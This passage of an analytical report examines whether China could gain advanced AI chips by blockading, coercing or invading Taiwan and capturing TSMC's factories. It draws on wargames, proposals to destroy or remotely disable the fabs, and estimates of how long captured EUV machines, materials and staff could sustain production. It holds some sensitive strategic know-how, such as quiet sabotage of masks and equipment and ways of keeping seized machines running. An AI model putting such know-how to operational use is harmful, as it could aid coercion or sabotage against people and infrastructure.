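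These results are weak evidence of whether Taiwan would give in, because Taiwan resists by assumption in every CSIS game. FDD's exercise, held in the summer of 2025 with a research centre at a Taipei university, focused more on political pressure. Five teams played China, Taiwan, the United States, Japan and other partners through three scenarios. In the first, China used disinformation, cyberattacks and coast guard patrols, and pressed Qatar to delay gas deliveries. The other two continued from there, one with the US Navy escorting tankers and one with it staying away.

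The players thought escorted convoys were feasible and would probably defeat the Chinese campaign. Without escorts, Taiwan's coast guard tried to bring in one gas tanker and up to two coal ships a day, and the government began rationing industrial power. The facilitator judged that China then had the advantage. FDD's exercise relied on the players' judgement far more than CSIS's models did, so it is better evidence of how officials might reason than of how many ships would get through.

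Neither project was designed to test whether China would end up with more AI chips. A blockade would at first leave China with fewer, because it would stop production at TSMC. The Taiwanese players in FDD's exercise also tightened chip exports to China. A peace agreement would not necessarily restore access either. Cancian suggests ending a blockade with concessions that save face for Beijing, such as letting international observers into Taiwan's customs houses, but those concessions would not give China the right to buy AI chips.

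### Buying TSMC under threat

China would need a settlement that restarted the factories, gave it a share of their output, and was acceptable to TSMC's suppliers and Washington. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) describes how China might gain control of the factories without an invasion. In its scenario, Chinese forces begin live-fire exercises around Taiwan on 1 May 2027. Beijing orders incoming ships to stop for inspection at Chinese ports or off Fujian, and insurers warn shippers away. As food and fuel run low, more people in Taiwan favour an accommodation.

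Meanwhile, Xi Jinping promises TSMC's suppliers and customers that their shipments will be safe, as will shipments of coal and gas to the power plants that serve its fabs. Even so, TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion by 1 August. The heads of SMIC and China's main chip fund then call TSMC's chairman and offer to buy 51% of the company with state credit, for about $153 billion at that valuation. If TSMC and Taipei accept, Beijing will protect traffic to the island. Otherwise, the exercises may go on for months.

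Collins and Erickson think Beijing might like these odds because Washington would have no invasion to repel and would have to fire first to break the cordon. They still call the scenario improbable. The Diplomat's *Would China Invade Taiwan for TSMC?* also says measures short of invasion are a credible way for Beijing to get an acceptable political outcome, but it treats TSMC's factories as a side benefit. If so, Beijing would probably want political concessions as well as chips, which would make a deal harder for Taipei to accept.

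For the takeover to work, Taipei has to give in while the fabs are still running. Xi's promise to spare them is meant to let China put pressure on the population without stopping chip production. But China would control only what reached the ports. Taipei would allocate the electricity, and it could send the fabs' share to hospitals and homes. It might even want chip production to stop, since players in FDD's exercise saw a fall in chip output as the likely trigger for wider intervention. How long Taiwan would hold out is very uncertain. Cancian cites an earlier CSIS study that found it "vexing" to estimate.

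The purchase would also be hard to complete. In 2023 American investors held 41% of the TSMC shares traded in Taipei and 68% of the New York-traded certificates that represent its shares. If they refused to sell, the Chinese buyers would need at least 86% of everyone else's shares. American authorities could also try to invalidate a coerced sale. Collins and Erickson recommend that Taiwan's government take a "golden share", which would let it veto any takeover, even if TSMC's shareholders gave in. The veto would not protect TSMC if the government itself gave in.

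TSMC's staff would also have to stay and work as carefully as before. Collins and Erickson expect some to refuse, work slowly or quietly sabotage equipment. Many executives are American citizens or have children who are, and they know that prominent businesspeople in China have disappeared at the government's whim. A purchase would probably keep more staff than an invasion, because their homes, salaries and colleagues would still be there. But it would also reopen the airports, so those who wanted to leave could.

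Foreign suppliers would have to keep selling too, since TSMC can't maintain or improve its factories without American, Dutch and Japanese companies. In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said an invasion would leave the factories "not operable". A change of owner wouldn't damage them, but an American-led embargo could still stop their supplies. Collins and Erickson think the suppliers obey American rules because they would rather lose the Chinese market than anger Washington. The suppliers might reconsider if Washington had just failed to keep the sea lanes to Taiwan open.

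### If Washington kept buying

Washington might not want suppliers to stop serving a Chinese-controlled TSMC, because an embargo would cut American companies off from most of their new AI chips. A president could instead let those companies keep buying, but TSMC could fill their orders only if it kept receiving machines, parts and chemicals. Those supplies would also keep the foundry working for China.

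This is the strongest argument that China could get chips by coercion. In support, Collins and Erickson point to Russian oil, which American officials avoided sanctioning seriously for more than a year after the invasion of Ukraine because they feared the cost at home. Collins and Erickson judge TSMC to be several times more important to the world economy than Russian oil. They also expect Beijing to keep selling chips to American companies, to strengthen those in Washington who favour accommodation.

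Even a small share of the output would matter. A tenth of the computing power that Nvidia is likely to produce in 2026 would be about 2.6 times Huawei's expected output. If Nvidia wouldn't sell, Huawei could have TSMC make its own chip designs on a process about twice as dense as SMIC's best.

But China might not get that share. The United States could keep supplying TSMC on condition that it sold no advanced chips to China, which is close to the present arrangement. Beijing could threaten to stop chip deliveries to American customers, but if Washington then cut off TSMC's supplies, the factories China had just bought would stand idle. Since each side could hurt the other badly, they would probably bargain over the number and quality of chips China received. China would still need high-bandwidth memory from South Korean or American companies, which a stake in TSMC wouldn't provide.

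China would get its best terms in any such bargain early and have trouble keeping them as the United States came to need Taiwan's chips less. Collins and Erickson think Beijing might forbid TSMC to invest in its Arizona plants. That would slow the shift away from Taiwan, but it would also give Washington a strong reason to pay for other factories.

Under the partial controls, China would risk its licensed chips, its spare parts and much of its foreign trade by pressing Taiwan. After a full cutoff, it would have fewer chips and parts to lose. The allies would also already have the legal powers to extend the cutoff to TSMC. Whether they would use them is less certain, because losing Taiwan's chips would hurt them much more than refusing to sell to China.

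### What Taiwan's partners might do

Washington's commitment to defend Taiwan is ambiguous, and the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 didn't clarify it. According to China's state news agency, Xinhua, as cited in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026), Xi pressed Trump to act rightly over the island, and Trump said Washington doesn't back independence for it. That is a long-standing American position, and it leaves open how the US Navy would respond to a quarantine.

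Experts have doubts about American intervention. In a CSIS survey, only 13% of the American experts and 9% of the Taiwanese ones were "completely confident" that the United States would intervene militarily against a quarantine. (Others may have thought it likely without being certain.)

FDD's exercise suggests that allies would wait for Washington. While China's pressure remained ambiguous, the American team offered Taiwan gas in return for investment in the United States, Britain privately sounded out Qatar, and the European Union planned a mild statement. Once the United States announced naval escorts, France, Germany and Italy considered sending up to six ships between them, and Australia considered sending two. These were players' choices rather than government promises, but they are somewhat more credible because the players were cautious even though FDD favours a firm response.

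The players were more willing to restrict technology than to send warships. In the scenario without escorts, the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands jointly announced a review of their export controls on chipmaking machines for China. The American team also moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Those four countries supply most of the machines and high-bandwidth memory that China lacks, so pressuring Taiwan for chips could trigger the full cutoff before Taipei had conceded anything.

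## Whether an invasion could capture TSMC's factories and staff intact

If the West ever imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia, "we must seize TSMC", the economist Chen Wenling told an audience at Renmin University in 2022. Chen was chief economist of a think tank that China's top planning agency oversees, according to The Japan Times. The Taipei Times reports that Chen also accused TSMC of rushing to build six factories in the United States and said China must not let it complete the move. (TSMC had announced only one American factory at the time.)

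Chen was not announcing government policy. The condition is odd, since Western governments imposed their harshest sanctions on Russia only after it invaded Ukraine. But a full chip cutoff might come close to meeting it without a war. Chen isn't the only person in China to see Taiwan's chip industry as a prize. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, quotes a popular Chinese columnist, Chen Feng, who called the industry a potential "springboard" for China's economic transformation.

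For a seizure to restore China's access to AI chips, six things would have to be true:

1. The invasion succeeds.
2. TSMC's factories survive it.
3. Enough of the staff stay and work carefully.
4. The machines keep running.
5. Materials and design software keep arriving.
6. The chips China gains outweigh what it loses by attacking.

If each of the six had a 70% chance of being true and none affected the others, the chance of all being true would be only about 12%. In practice, they strongly affect one another. If Taiwan surrendered within days, the factories would probably survive and most of the staff would still be there. A long war would make both much less likely.

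### What the invasion war games found

The best-known public wargames of an invasion come from CSIS. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes 24 simulations of a Chinese landing in 2026. Some rules came from past landings, such as Normandy and Okinawa, and others from weapons data, such as how many missiles it takes to cover an airfield. The same rules decided the fighting in every run, so the results didn't depend on an umpire's opinion. Most runs covered about three weeks of war.

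| Assumptions | Result | Share of Taiwan that China held at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | Two clear Chinese defeats and a stalemate going against China | 7% on average |
| Worse for Taiwan | Mostly stalemates, with a few clear Chinese defeats | 17% on average |
| Better for Taiwan | Clear Chinese defeats | 2% on average |
| Taiwan fights alone | China takes Taipei after ten weeks | All of it |
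| Japan stays neutral and US bombers can't help | Chinese victory | Still growing when the game ended |

Under the most likely assumptions, China lost at least 90% of its landing fleet, which left about 30,000 troops ashore with only the supplies that aircraft could bring. This outcome requires Taiwan to keep fighting and the United States to join within days, use its bases in Japan and have enough long-range anti-ship missiles.

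Classified Pentagon war games reportedly go worse for the United States. Cancian and colleagues suspect that those games rely heavily on performance data for individual weapons, which can make landing and supplying an army look easier than it was in past wars.

McKinney and Harris thought in *Broken Nest* (2021) that China could probably take Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told them that the goal was to win in 14 hours and that American and Japanese forces would need 24 to respond. But in the CSIS war game in which Taiwan had no outside help, China took ten weeks to conquer the island, so winning in 14 hours would require Taiwan's government to surrender almost immediately.

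Studies published in 2026 also disagree. The German Marshall Fund's scenarios, which experts wrote without a war game, include a failed invasion that lasts several months and kills up to 100,000 Chinese troops, according to Lokmat Times' *China could suffer up to 100,000 casualties in failed Taiwan invasion* (2026). The Mitchell Institute, an American centre for aerospace studies, concluded from a simulation that by 2035 the US Air Force, on its present course, couldn't reliably stop an invasion. PerspectivesMed's *Confrontation sino-américaine* quotes a sceptical reply from Mathieu Duchâtel of the Institut Montaigne in Paris, who notes that American defence think tanks tend to push for the strongest possible posture. He also thinks short-term trends should worry China, because American forces did well in 2026 against Venezuela and Iran, which had Chinese and Russian air defences.

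On this evidence, an invasion in the next few years would probably fail if the United States fought from Japan and probably succeed if the United States stayed out.

Even a successful invasion might take weeks to reach TSMC's factories, which are in Tainan in the south, Taichung in the centre and Hsinchu in the north. In a simulated invasion in which Taiwan fought alone, Chinese troops took Tainan after three weeks and Taichung by the end of the sixth, as the defenders fell back from one river to the next. Hsinchu is further up the coast. Taiwan would have had plenty of time to disable the factories before Chinese troops arrived.

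In the stalemates that favoured China, Chinese forces had taken Tainan and Kaohsiung or were about to. American aircraft were bombing the captured ports and airports while Chinese engineers tried to repair them. China might then have held some of TSMC's factories without a safe port for shipping goods in or out.

A surrender in the first days would give China its best chance of finding the fabs intact. CSIS again assumed this would not happen, and Taiwan's government is trying to make it less likely. In July 2026 it put more than 370 officials in Nantou county through a simulated blockade, earthquake and invasion, according to The Straits Times' *Inside Taiwan's nightmare scenario*. The minister in charge admitted that many shortcomings remained. Such exercises prepare officials to keep services going, but they are weak evidence of how long the public would hold out.

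### What earthquakes show about a fab at war

A fab can stop working even if no bomb hits it. Shaking can spoil wafers and knock the lithography machines out of alignment. On 21 January 2025, a magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck southern Taiwan. TSMC (2025) found no structural damage to its fabs, and their power and water were working normally, but the company still had to scrap wafers.

Estimates of how many TSMC wafers an earthquake damaged vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* puts the number at up to 20,000 and reports that TSMC evacuated staff, halted production and would probably have to recalibrate its tools. Taiwanese press reports relayed by TrendForce put the damage at more than 55,000 wafers at two fabs. The shaking may have affected 30% to 40% of the equipment at Fab 18, a new building with a high earthquake rating, and it affected about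 half at the older Fab 14.

TSMC's loss after insurance was about NT$5.3 billion, or roughly $160 million, according to the company's annual report. That is less than 2% of its revenue for that month. An earthquake in April 2024 had cost it about NT$3 billion.

These losses were small because TSMC could recover quickly. It had electricity, water, spare parts and thousands of people who knew the machines, and it could call in the toolmakers' engineers. After an invasion, it might have only some of its own staff. The shaking could also go on for weeks.

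Dust is another danger. A particle too small to see can ruin a chip, so staff wear special suits and fans constantly filter the air in a fab's clean rooms. The fans stop if the power fails, and a hole in the wall would let in far more dust than they could remove.

TSMC warns in its annual report that shortages of electricity or water could interrupt production. In July 2026 Taiwan's economics ministry defended the chip industry's resilience after Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, warned that disruption to the island's energy supply could devastate the world economy (Focus Taiwan, *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning*, 2026). That resilience would be hard to maintain in a war, which CSIS expects to leave Taiwan without electricity and basic services even if the defence succeeds.

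The buildings and many of the machines could survive if neither side aimed at them, but production would almost certainly stop. China would have some reason to spare the fabs. Trump said in 2024 that Beijing would hesitate to bombard Taiwan because it didn't want to lose them. China's opponents would have an incentive to destroy them.

### The proposal to destroy TSMC

McKinney and Harris proposed in 2021 that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. China relied on TSMC's chips, so losing them would shut down its high-tech industries in the middle of a war. McKinney and Harris argued that Beijing might then decide that an invasion was not worth it, without Washington having to threaten a great-power war.

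They cited a precedent from the Second World War, when Sweden threatened to wreck its iron mines if Germany attacked. They also suggested that Taiwan publicise plans to fire missiles at mainland fabs, including SMIC's in Shanghai.

Taiwan would struggle to make a threat to destroy its own chip factories believable. The threat is meant to prevent an invasion, so carrying it out after one had begun would only add to Taiwan's losses. Leaders who still hoped to win or negotiate would want to keep the country's most valuable industry. McKinney and Harris suggested an automatic mechanism that would destroy the factories once an invasion was confirmed. That would take the decision away from reluctant leaders, but a false alarm could destroy the factories when there was no invasion.

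Some American officials have talked of the United States destroying TSMC's plants itself. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Trump, said in 2023 that the US and its allies would destroy them rather than let China become the OPEC of silicon chips. He did not say that a specific plan existed (Sims, *Former Trump official claims the US would destroy TSMC plants*). Elbridge Colby, as Trump's nominee for the Pentagon's top policy job, had also called for "destroying TSMC" if China was about to capture it, and thought the task shouldn't be left to Taiwan (Tom's Hardware, *Trump nominee favors destroying TSMC fabs if China invades Taiwan*).

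The United States would probably have the means to destroy the factories after China captured them. In the CSIS war games, it could hit captured ports and air bases on Taiwan with long-range missiles, and a chip factory is also a large, fixed target. To keep the factories after capturing them, China would therefore have to end the war or persuade the US government that their survival was in its own interest.

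Washington would have strong reasons to want that. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, answered the idea with "No, no, no" and estimated that it would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in January 2026 that losing Taiwan's chip capacity would be an "economic apocalypse". A 2022 industry report cited in Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* estimated that cutting off Taiwan's chips would reduce American output by 11% and Chinese output by 16%.

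McKinney replies that an invasion would already have done much of this damage. That is right about the first months, when the factories would be idle anyway. It is less convincing about later years, because a damaged factory might reopen, unlike a demolished one.

CFR's *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* gives three reasons against threatening to destroy the company's fabs. China wanted Taiwan long before the island made chips, so the fate of the fabs would hardly change its decision on whether to invade. Talk of destroying the industry Taiwan is proudest of helps Chinese propaganda and could weaken the public's will to resist. The United States could also make the fabs useless by withholding machines and support. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan needs advanced chips to build missiles.

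Chen Ming-tong, the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, took a similar view in October 2022, when he told lawmakers that TSMC couldn't continue production without foreign components and equipment such as ASML's. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that even if China got hold of the "golden hen", it would lay no golden eggs. Taiwan's defence minister later said the country would not let the United States blow up TSMC.

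McKinney answers that these reassurances are almost an invitation to take TSMC. China surprised many experts with what it achieved on older DUV machines, and McKinney expects its engineers to eventually find a "good enough" way to run captured machines. CFR is more convincing about motives than about support. Beijing's claim to Taiwan does predate chips, but withholding support, unlike demolition, would keep the fabs idle only if several governments kept it up for years.

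The threat would also deter China less after a full cutoff, because China would already have lost TSMC's chips and would have only the hope of capturing the factories left to lose. McKinney similarly argues that export controls in general reduce the shock China would suffer in a war.

### The remote shut-off

Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC can disable EUV machines remotely. According to the Taipei Times account, ASML reassured Dutch officials that it could do so, and the Netherlands had simulated an invasion to assess the risks. The sources were anonymous, and both companies declined to comment.

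A threat to shut off the machines is more believable than a threat of demolition, mainly because a shut-off does less harm. ASML could presumably switch the machines back on after a false alarm or a successful defence. McKinney also thinks the threat is more credible because it involves ASML and the Dutch government, who wouldn't be destroying their own country's main industry.

However, the signal has to reach the machines, and before landing China could cut the fifteen undersea cables that connect Taiwan to the internet. McKinney considers Taiwan's satellite links too limited and too easy to jam to replace them. *Taiwan throttles internet during annual anti-China military drills* (Nerozzi, 2026) reports that Taiwan deliberately slowed its internet during its August 2026 drills to practise for such an attack. The companies could send the signal as soon as an attack looked likely, but that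 would stop most of the world's production of advanced chips while peace was still possible.

Staff inside the fabs might not need the signal. TSMC does some of the routine maintenance on its EUV machines and has access to their systems, so its engineers could probably disable them by hand. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, consider quiet sabotage of key equipment more credible than blowing up the fabs. They give the example of lithography masks, which are made using electron beams, lasers and chemicals that people could tamper with. They still regard sabotage as a last resort.

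Either method would still leave China with something it could use. The reported shut-off applies only to EUV machines, and SMIC's engineers already know how to make 7 nm chips with DUV. Chinese researchers could also study the disabled EUV machines, though that would help them least with making the mirrors.

### Whether the engineers would stay

China would need TSMC's people at least as much as its machines. Much of what they know is tacit, meaning they learned it through practice and can't fully write it down. An experienced engineer may recognise from a pattern of faulty chips which of several hundred steps has gone wrong. Yadav and Reason think the most advanced machines might not work properly for even a day without skilled people looking after them.

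McKinney and Harris wanted the United States and its allies to offer TSMC's engineers refuge and to plan their rapid evacuation. Yadav and Reason judge an evacuation unlikely because planners would have to identify the irreplaceable people in advance, and those people would have to be willing to return if Taiwan survived. Sims cites an estimate that evacuating the staff could cost the world economy more than $1 trillion.

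Timing is probably the biggest obstacle to evacuating TSMC's engineers. In the CSIS games, the Chinese navy surrounds Taiwan at the start of the war and stops ships and aircraft from reaching it, so the engineers would have to leave before the war started. But Taiwan's government would want them to stay then, because their departure would halt production and alarm everyone else. It might also call some of them up as reservists. Some employees with foreign passports would leave on their own, but most of the staff would probably still be on the island when it fell.

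That would help, but China would still have to get careful work out of them. It could take away passports, threaten families and punish absence, but it couldn't easily tell deliberate damage from bad luck, because even a well-run fab has unexplained defects and a war would add many more. The processor in Nvidia's H100 covers about 8 cm². At 0.1 defects per cm², the yield formula used earlier for Huawei's chips gives 44% working dies. If a few resentful engineers raised the defect rate to 0.3 per cm², only 9% would work.

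High pay might persuade more engineers to keep working than threats would. Chinese recruiters already reportedly offer Taiwanese engineers very high salaries, and Taiwan's wrecked economy would offer few other good jobs. Many people with families to support would probably accept, even if they hated the new owners. But the best engineers would have the most choice if they could leave Taiwan, because TSMC's plants in Arizona and every rival chipmaker would want to hire them.

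China could send SMIC's engineers to supervise TSMC's remaining staff. The engineers would be useful on the DUV machines and in many other parts of the fab. But SMIC has never run an EUV production line, so its engineers would have to learn the most advanced processes from TSMC's staff.

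## Whether captured factories could keep making advanced chips

Even if China captured TSMC's factories intact and enough of the staff agreed to work, it would still have to keep the machines running and find materials, memory and chip designs. The chips would also have to be worth more to China than what it lost by attacking. Most people who have written about this expect the factories to stop. They are probably right that China couldn't sustain TSMC's normal output, but China could benefit from much less, and a small part of the capacity would be easier to keep running than all of it.

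### The case that the factories would be worthless

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in the summer of 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force." He said the factory depends on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for everything from chemicals and spare parts to engineering software, according to NBC Bay Area. Taiwan's economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, agreed that an invasion would leave the world without the island's chips, according to the Taipei Times (2022). Both had good reason to make the factories sound useless to an invader, but Liu was also unusually well placed to know what the factories needed.

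McCallion (2022) calls the captured factories a "hollow prize" in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*. McCallion works at Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint. An industry study found at least 50 points in the chip supply chain where production is concentrated in one region, most of them in the United States or allied countries. If those suppliers stopped selling, McCallion argues, China would have no substitute for ASML's EUV machines or for equipment from the large American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Even if the captured fabs ran for a while, they would soon fall behind as competitors kept upgrading.

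McCallion also quotes a commission that advises the US Congress on China. The commission concluded in 2021 that an uncontrolled shutdown would damage a fab's equipment and that repairing or replacing it would take months or years.

McCallion argues convincingly that China would have little chance of preserving TSMC's lead over other chipmakers. The argument is a weaker reason to expect the captured factories to produce no chips at all, because it includes no estimate of how long the supplies already in Taiwan would last or how much output China would need.

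### Keeping the EUV machines running

TSMC had 56% of the world's installed EUV machines in 2024, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*. ASML had shipped more than 200 by then, so TSMC probably had at least 110. Bloomberg's article about the remote shut-off, carried by the Taipei Times, cites people familiar with the machines who said the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts.

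Some of the fastest wear is in the light source, especially the collector, the large mirror that gathers the light. According to ASML's own 2021 figures, summarised in Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, a collector lost 10% of its performance after 200 billion pulses, which takes about 46 days at 50,000 pulses a second. If it kept losing 10% of what remained every 46 days and nobody cleaned or replaced it, half the light would be gone after about ten months. A 250-watt source would then deliver 125 watts, no more than ASML's early production machines, so the machine would still run, but more slowly.

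Even with ASML's full support, the machines were available only 75% to 95% of the time in 2021. ASML hopes its newest model will reach 90% availability by the end of 2026, according to Bits&Chips.

Some of the skills and parts for this work are already in Taiwan. TSMC's engineers have patented a way to replace and refill the device that releases the tin droplets (Tu, Chang and colleagues, 2024, *Replacement and refill method for droplet generator*). TRUMPF, which makes the laser, trains ASML's staff to do over 95% of the servicing and sends its own specialists for the rest. It has a spare-parts centre in Taiwan and is investing in a site there for large-scale repairs of its products, according to Schilling in *The reliability of our products is crucial*. ASML also makes some modules and measuring systems in Taiwan.

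China might capture all of this. Repair workshops would be especially useful, because many worn parts can be reused. ASML's *Strategic report* gives a reuse rate of 90% for parts returned from customers and its own factory. But many of those repairs depend on ASML's suppliers, and the work is extensive. Servicing and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of ASML's sales, according to *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*.

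Nobody has published a failure rate for EUV machines without outside support, so the following case is only an illustration. Suppose that China captures 100 working machines, that no parts arrive, and that half the machines still running fail every six months. Then

machines running after t months = 100 × (1/2)^(t/6)

which gives 50 after six months and 25 after a year.

Engineers would strip some of the failed machines for parts to repair others. If each stripped machine provided enough parts to repair one other, 25 of the first 50 machines to fail would run again, and the number running would fall by a quarter every six months. If each provided enough parts to repair three, the number running would fall by an eighth every six months.

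| Months after capture | No repairs | One repair per stripped machine | Three repairs per stripped machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 50 | 75 | 88 |
| 12 | 25 | 56 | 77 |
| 24 | 6 | 32 | 59 |

Stripping machines for parts greatly slows the decline but can't reverse it, since every repair uses up a machine that nobody can replace. The last column is probably too optimistic, because stripping works best when machines fail for different reasons. If most stopped because of worn collectors, few would have a good one to salvage. Labour would be a smaller problem. On newer machines, engineers can replace a faulty mirror in 8 to 10 hours, compared with 48 on the older design, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*.

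The other machines in the fab also need support, and CFR names those from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in particular. China has better substitutes for these, since its etching and thin-film deposition machines are at or near the level that advanced chips require, according to ChinaTalk. Equipment for finding tiny defects would be harder to replace.

### How many machines China would need

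Foreign makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would presumably stop selling to China, so China's own memory production would limit how many AI chips it could make. Better processors would let China get more computing from the same amount of memory.

Epoch AI forecasts that Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will be enough for around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. This assumes the memory is used with SMIC's processors, which get a ninth as much computing power from each gigabyte as Nvidia's do. If captured TSMC lines made processors as good as Nvidia's, the same memory would be enough for about 9 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of Nvidia's expected output.

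That is an upper limit, because by 2028 Nvidia will probably use newer processes than the captured lines have, and China's memory makers would have to keep expanding without foreign machines or servicing. Even half that amount would be more than four times what SMIC's processors could provide. But the gain would be small in the first year or so. With the Chinese memory available in 2026, TSMC's lines would support about 315,000 H100-equivalents a year, compared with 115,000 from SMIC's.

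Nine million H100-equivalents is about 40% of Nvidia's 2026 production, and TSMC's revenue allows a rough estimate of how many EUV machines that would take. Processes at 7 nm and below brought in 74% of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), and 77% in the fourth quarter, according to IDC's *TSMC 4Q25 Financial Results*. According to heise's *Chip manufacturing*, 5 nm accounts for 35% and 3 nm for 28%, which leaves about 14% for 7 nm. Wafers bring in about 85% of TSMC's total revenue, so the 3 nm and 5 nm lines, which depend on EUV, bring in about half of the total.

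TSMC's largest customer, probably Nvidia, provided 19% of its revenue. Nvidia's chips therefore use, at most, a little over a third of TSMC's EUV capacity, and China would need about a seventh of that total capacity, or 15 machines out of 100. In the illustrative case, the number of working machines would fall below 15 after 16 months without repairs, or after more than three years if parts from each stripped machine could repair one other. China could also leave most of the machines switched off until it had enough memory chips, and save their parts.

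Losing ASML's support would therefore end TSMC's role as supplier to the world much sooner than it would end China's ability to make some advanced AI chips. That ability would then depend on the other inputs the chips require.

### Materials, masks, software and designs

TSMC doesn't publish how many days' supply it holds, so the times in this table are rough guesses for fabs running at normal speed.

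| Input | Main suppliers | Supply in Taiwan and how long it might last | Nearest Chinese substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV parts and servicing | ASML, Zeiss, TRUMPF | Parts at fabs and repair centres: months | Laboratory prototypes |
| Photoresist | Japanese companies | Stock in cold storage: weeks to a few months | Under 1% of the immersion market; EUV resist barely begun |
| Other chemicals and gases | Many firms, often with plants near the fabs | Stock and local plants: months | Good for many, doubtful at the highest purity |
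| Blank wafers | Japanese, Taiwanese, German and South Korean firms | Stock and local plants: months or longer | Chinese 300 mm wafers |
| Masks | TSMC, with Japanese blanks and tools | Masks for chips in production: years | Masks for older processes |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Installed copies: until licences expire, or longer | Chinese tools for some steps |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks awaiting packaging: weeks | CXMT, in small quantities |
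| Chip designs | Nvidia, AMD, Apple and others | Layouts and masks: they age but don't run out | Huawei, Cambricon and T-Head |

Photoresist is probably the most urgent of the materials. A six-week stock would last about ten months if the fabs ran at a seventh of their normal rate, but photoresist often spoils within a year, even when kept cold. A Japanese embargo could therefore stop the EUV lines before the machines wore out.

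China would be better placed for wafers and ordinary chemicals. TSMC has five main suppliers for each of wafers, chemicals, lithography materials, gases and polishing supplies, and most of the chemical suppliers have put their new plants close to its fabs. GlobalWafers makes silicon wafers of up to 12 inches (300 mm) in Hsinchu, according to *From Silicon Shield to Carbon Lock-in* (2022). If China invaded, it would capture these plants along with the fabs, but many would still need imported ingredients. TSMC's purchases are also concentrated, with three suppliers accounting for 55% in 2025.

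Masks wear out slowly, and TSMC has its own electron-beam equipment to inspect and repair them. It also makes its own pellicles, the thin films that keep dust off EUV masks. A fab could use the masks already in Taiwan to keep printing today's Nvidia processors without Nvidia's consent. Changing those designs would be much harder, and so would making new EUV masks once the Japanese blanks ran out.

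Software is the input China could most easily keep. It doesn't wear out, and a government that had just seized TSMC would be unlikely to respect a licence. The suppliers could stop updates and disable copies that check in over the internet, which would hurt most when engineers tried to develop a new process. TSMC's own files would help Chinese designers a great deal. They include around 93,000 ready-made circuit blocks and some 4,000 design kits, which specify what each process can print.

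Huawei would still need a year or more to redesign its chips for TSMC's 3 nm or 5 nm lines. It could start production sooner at 7 nm, because TSMC has already made Ascend processors on that process to fill the order Huawei placed in secret.

### What China might still get, and when

Some AI chips would be in Taiwan for packaging when an invasion began. At Nvidia's 2026 rate, each week's output left on the island would amount to about 440,000 H100-equivalents, or half of Huawei's expected output for the year. China could use the finished chips as soon as it shipped them home. A week's supply of Nvidia's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be even harder for China to get elsewhere, since it is 1.4 times what Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei in all of 2026. But chips and memory are small and valuable, so their owners would fly out as much as they could as a crisis grew.

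Partly processed wafers would be a larger stock. They usually amount to about three months' production, or roughly 5.8 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia processors. A loss of power would ruin many of them. If a tenth survived, and China obtained memory for the processors, they would add about 580,000 H100-equivalents within several months of a restart.

TSMC made its first 7 nm chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, as SMIC does now. TSMC's older 7 nm lines bring in roughly $14 billion a year, or 14% of its wafer revenue. Huawei's secret $500 million order, enough for up to 1.1 million H100-equivalents, was worth about two weeks of those lines' normal output.

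But China has a worse shortage of HBM than of 7 nm processors, so the captured lines could help most with chips like Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which probably doesn't need HBM. Doubling Huawei's expected 2026 output of that chip would add about 375,000 H100-equivalents a year, perhaps starting a year after the capture. The extra chips would be useful mainly for running models.

TSMC's engineers could help China make more chips in its own factories. Industry insiders put the yield of China's advanced DUV process at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times. If the engineers closed that gap at SMIC, each wafer would provide twice as many working processors. For the Ascend 950, that could add the equivalent of about half a million H100s a year at 2026 volumes, within perhaps one to three years. But the higher yield would add almost nothing while memory remained the bottleneck,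 and China can already hire some of these engineers without a war.

Studying and copying captured machines might speed up China's own EUV programme, but it would probably provide no extra computing power before the 2030s. Chinese engineers already have second-hand parts, but complete machines would let them see how everything fits together and would come with software and service records.

The parts of an EUV machine that wear out fastest may also be the ones China can copy soonest. China's prototypes are strongest in the light source and weakest in the mirrors that form the image. Those mirrors last much longer than the light source's collectors and droplet generators, whose performance ASML's engineers reported in *Laser produced plasma EUV sources for N5 HVM and beyond* (2021). China could therefore keep the captured mirrors and eventually fit its own light sources to them. This is the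 best technical reply to McCallion, because China would have working EUV machines without having to match Zeiss's mirrors. But the light sources Chinese companies have shown so far are much too weak, so the machines might stand idle for years.

China would gain most if the alliance divided and foreign suppliers came back. With enough memory and parts from abroad, making even a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output in the captured factories would give China 2.3 million H100-equivalents a year, starting a few months after a deal was reached and the factories restarted.

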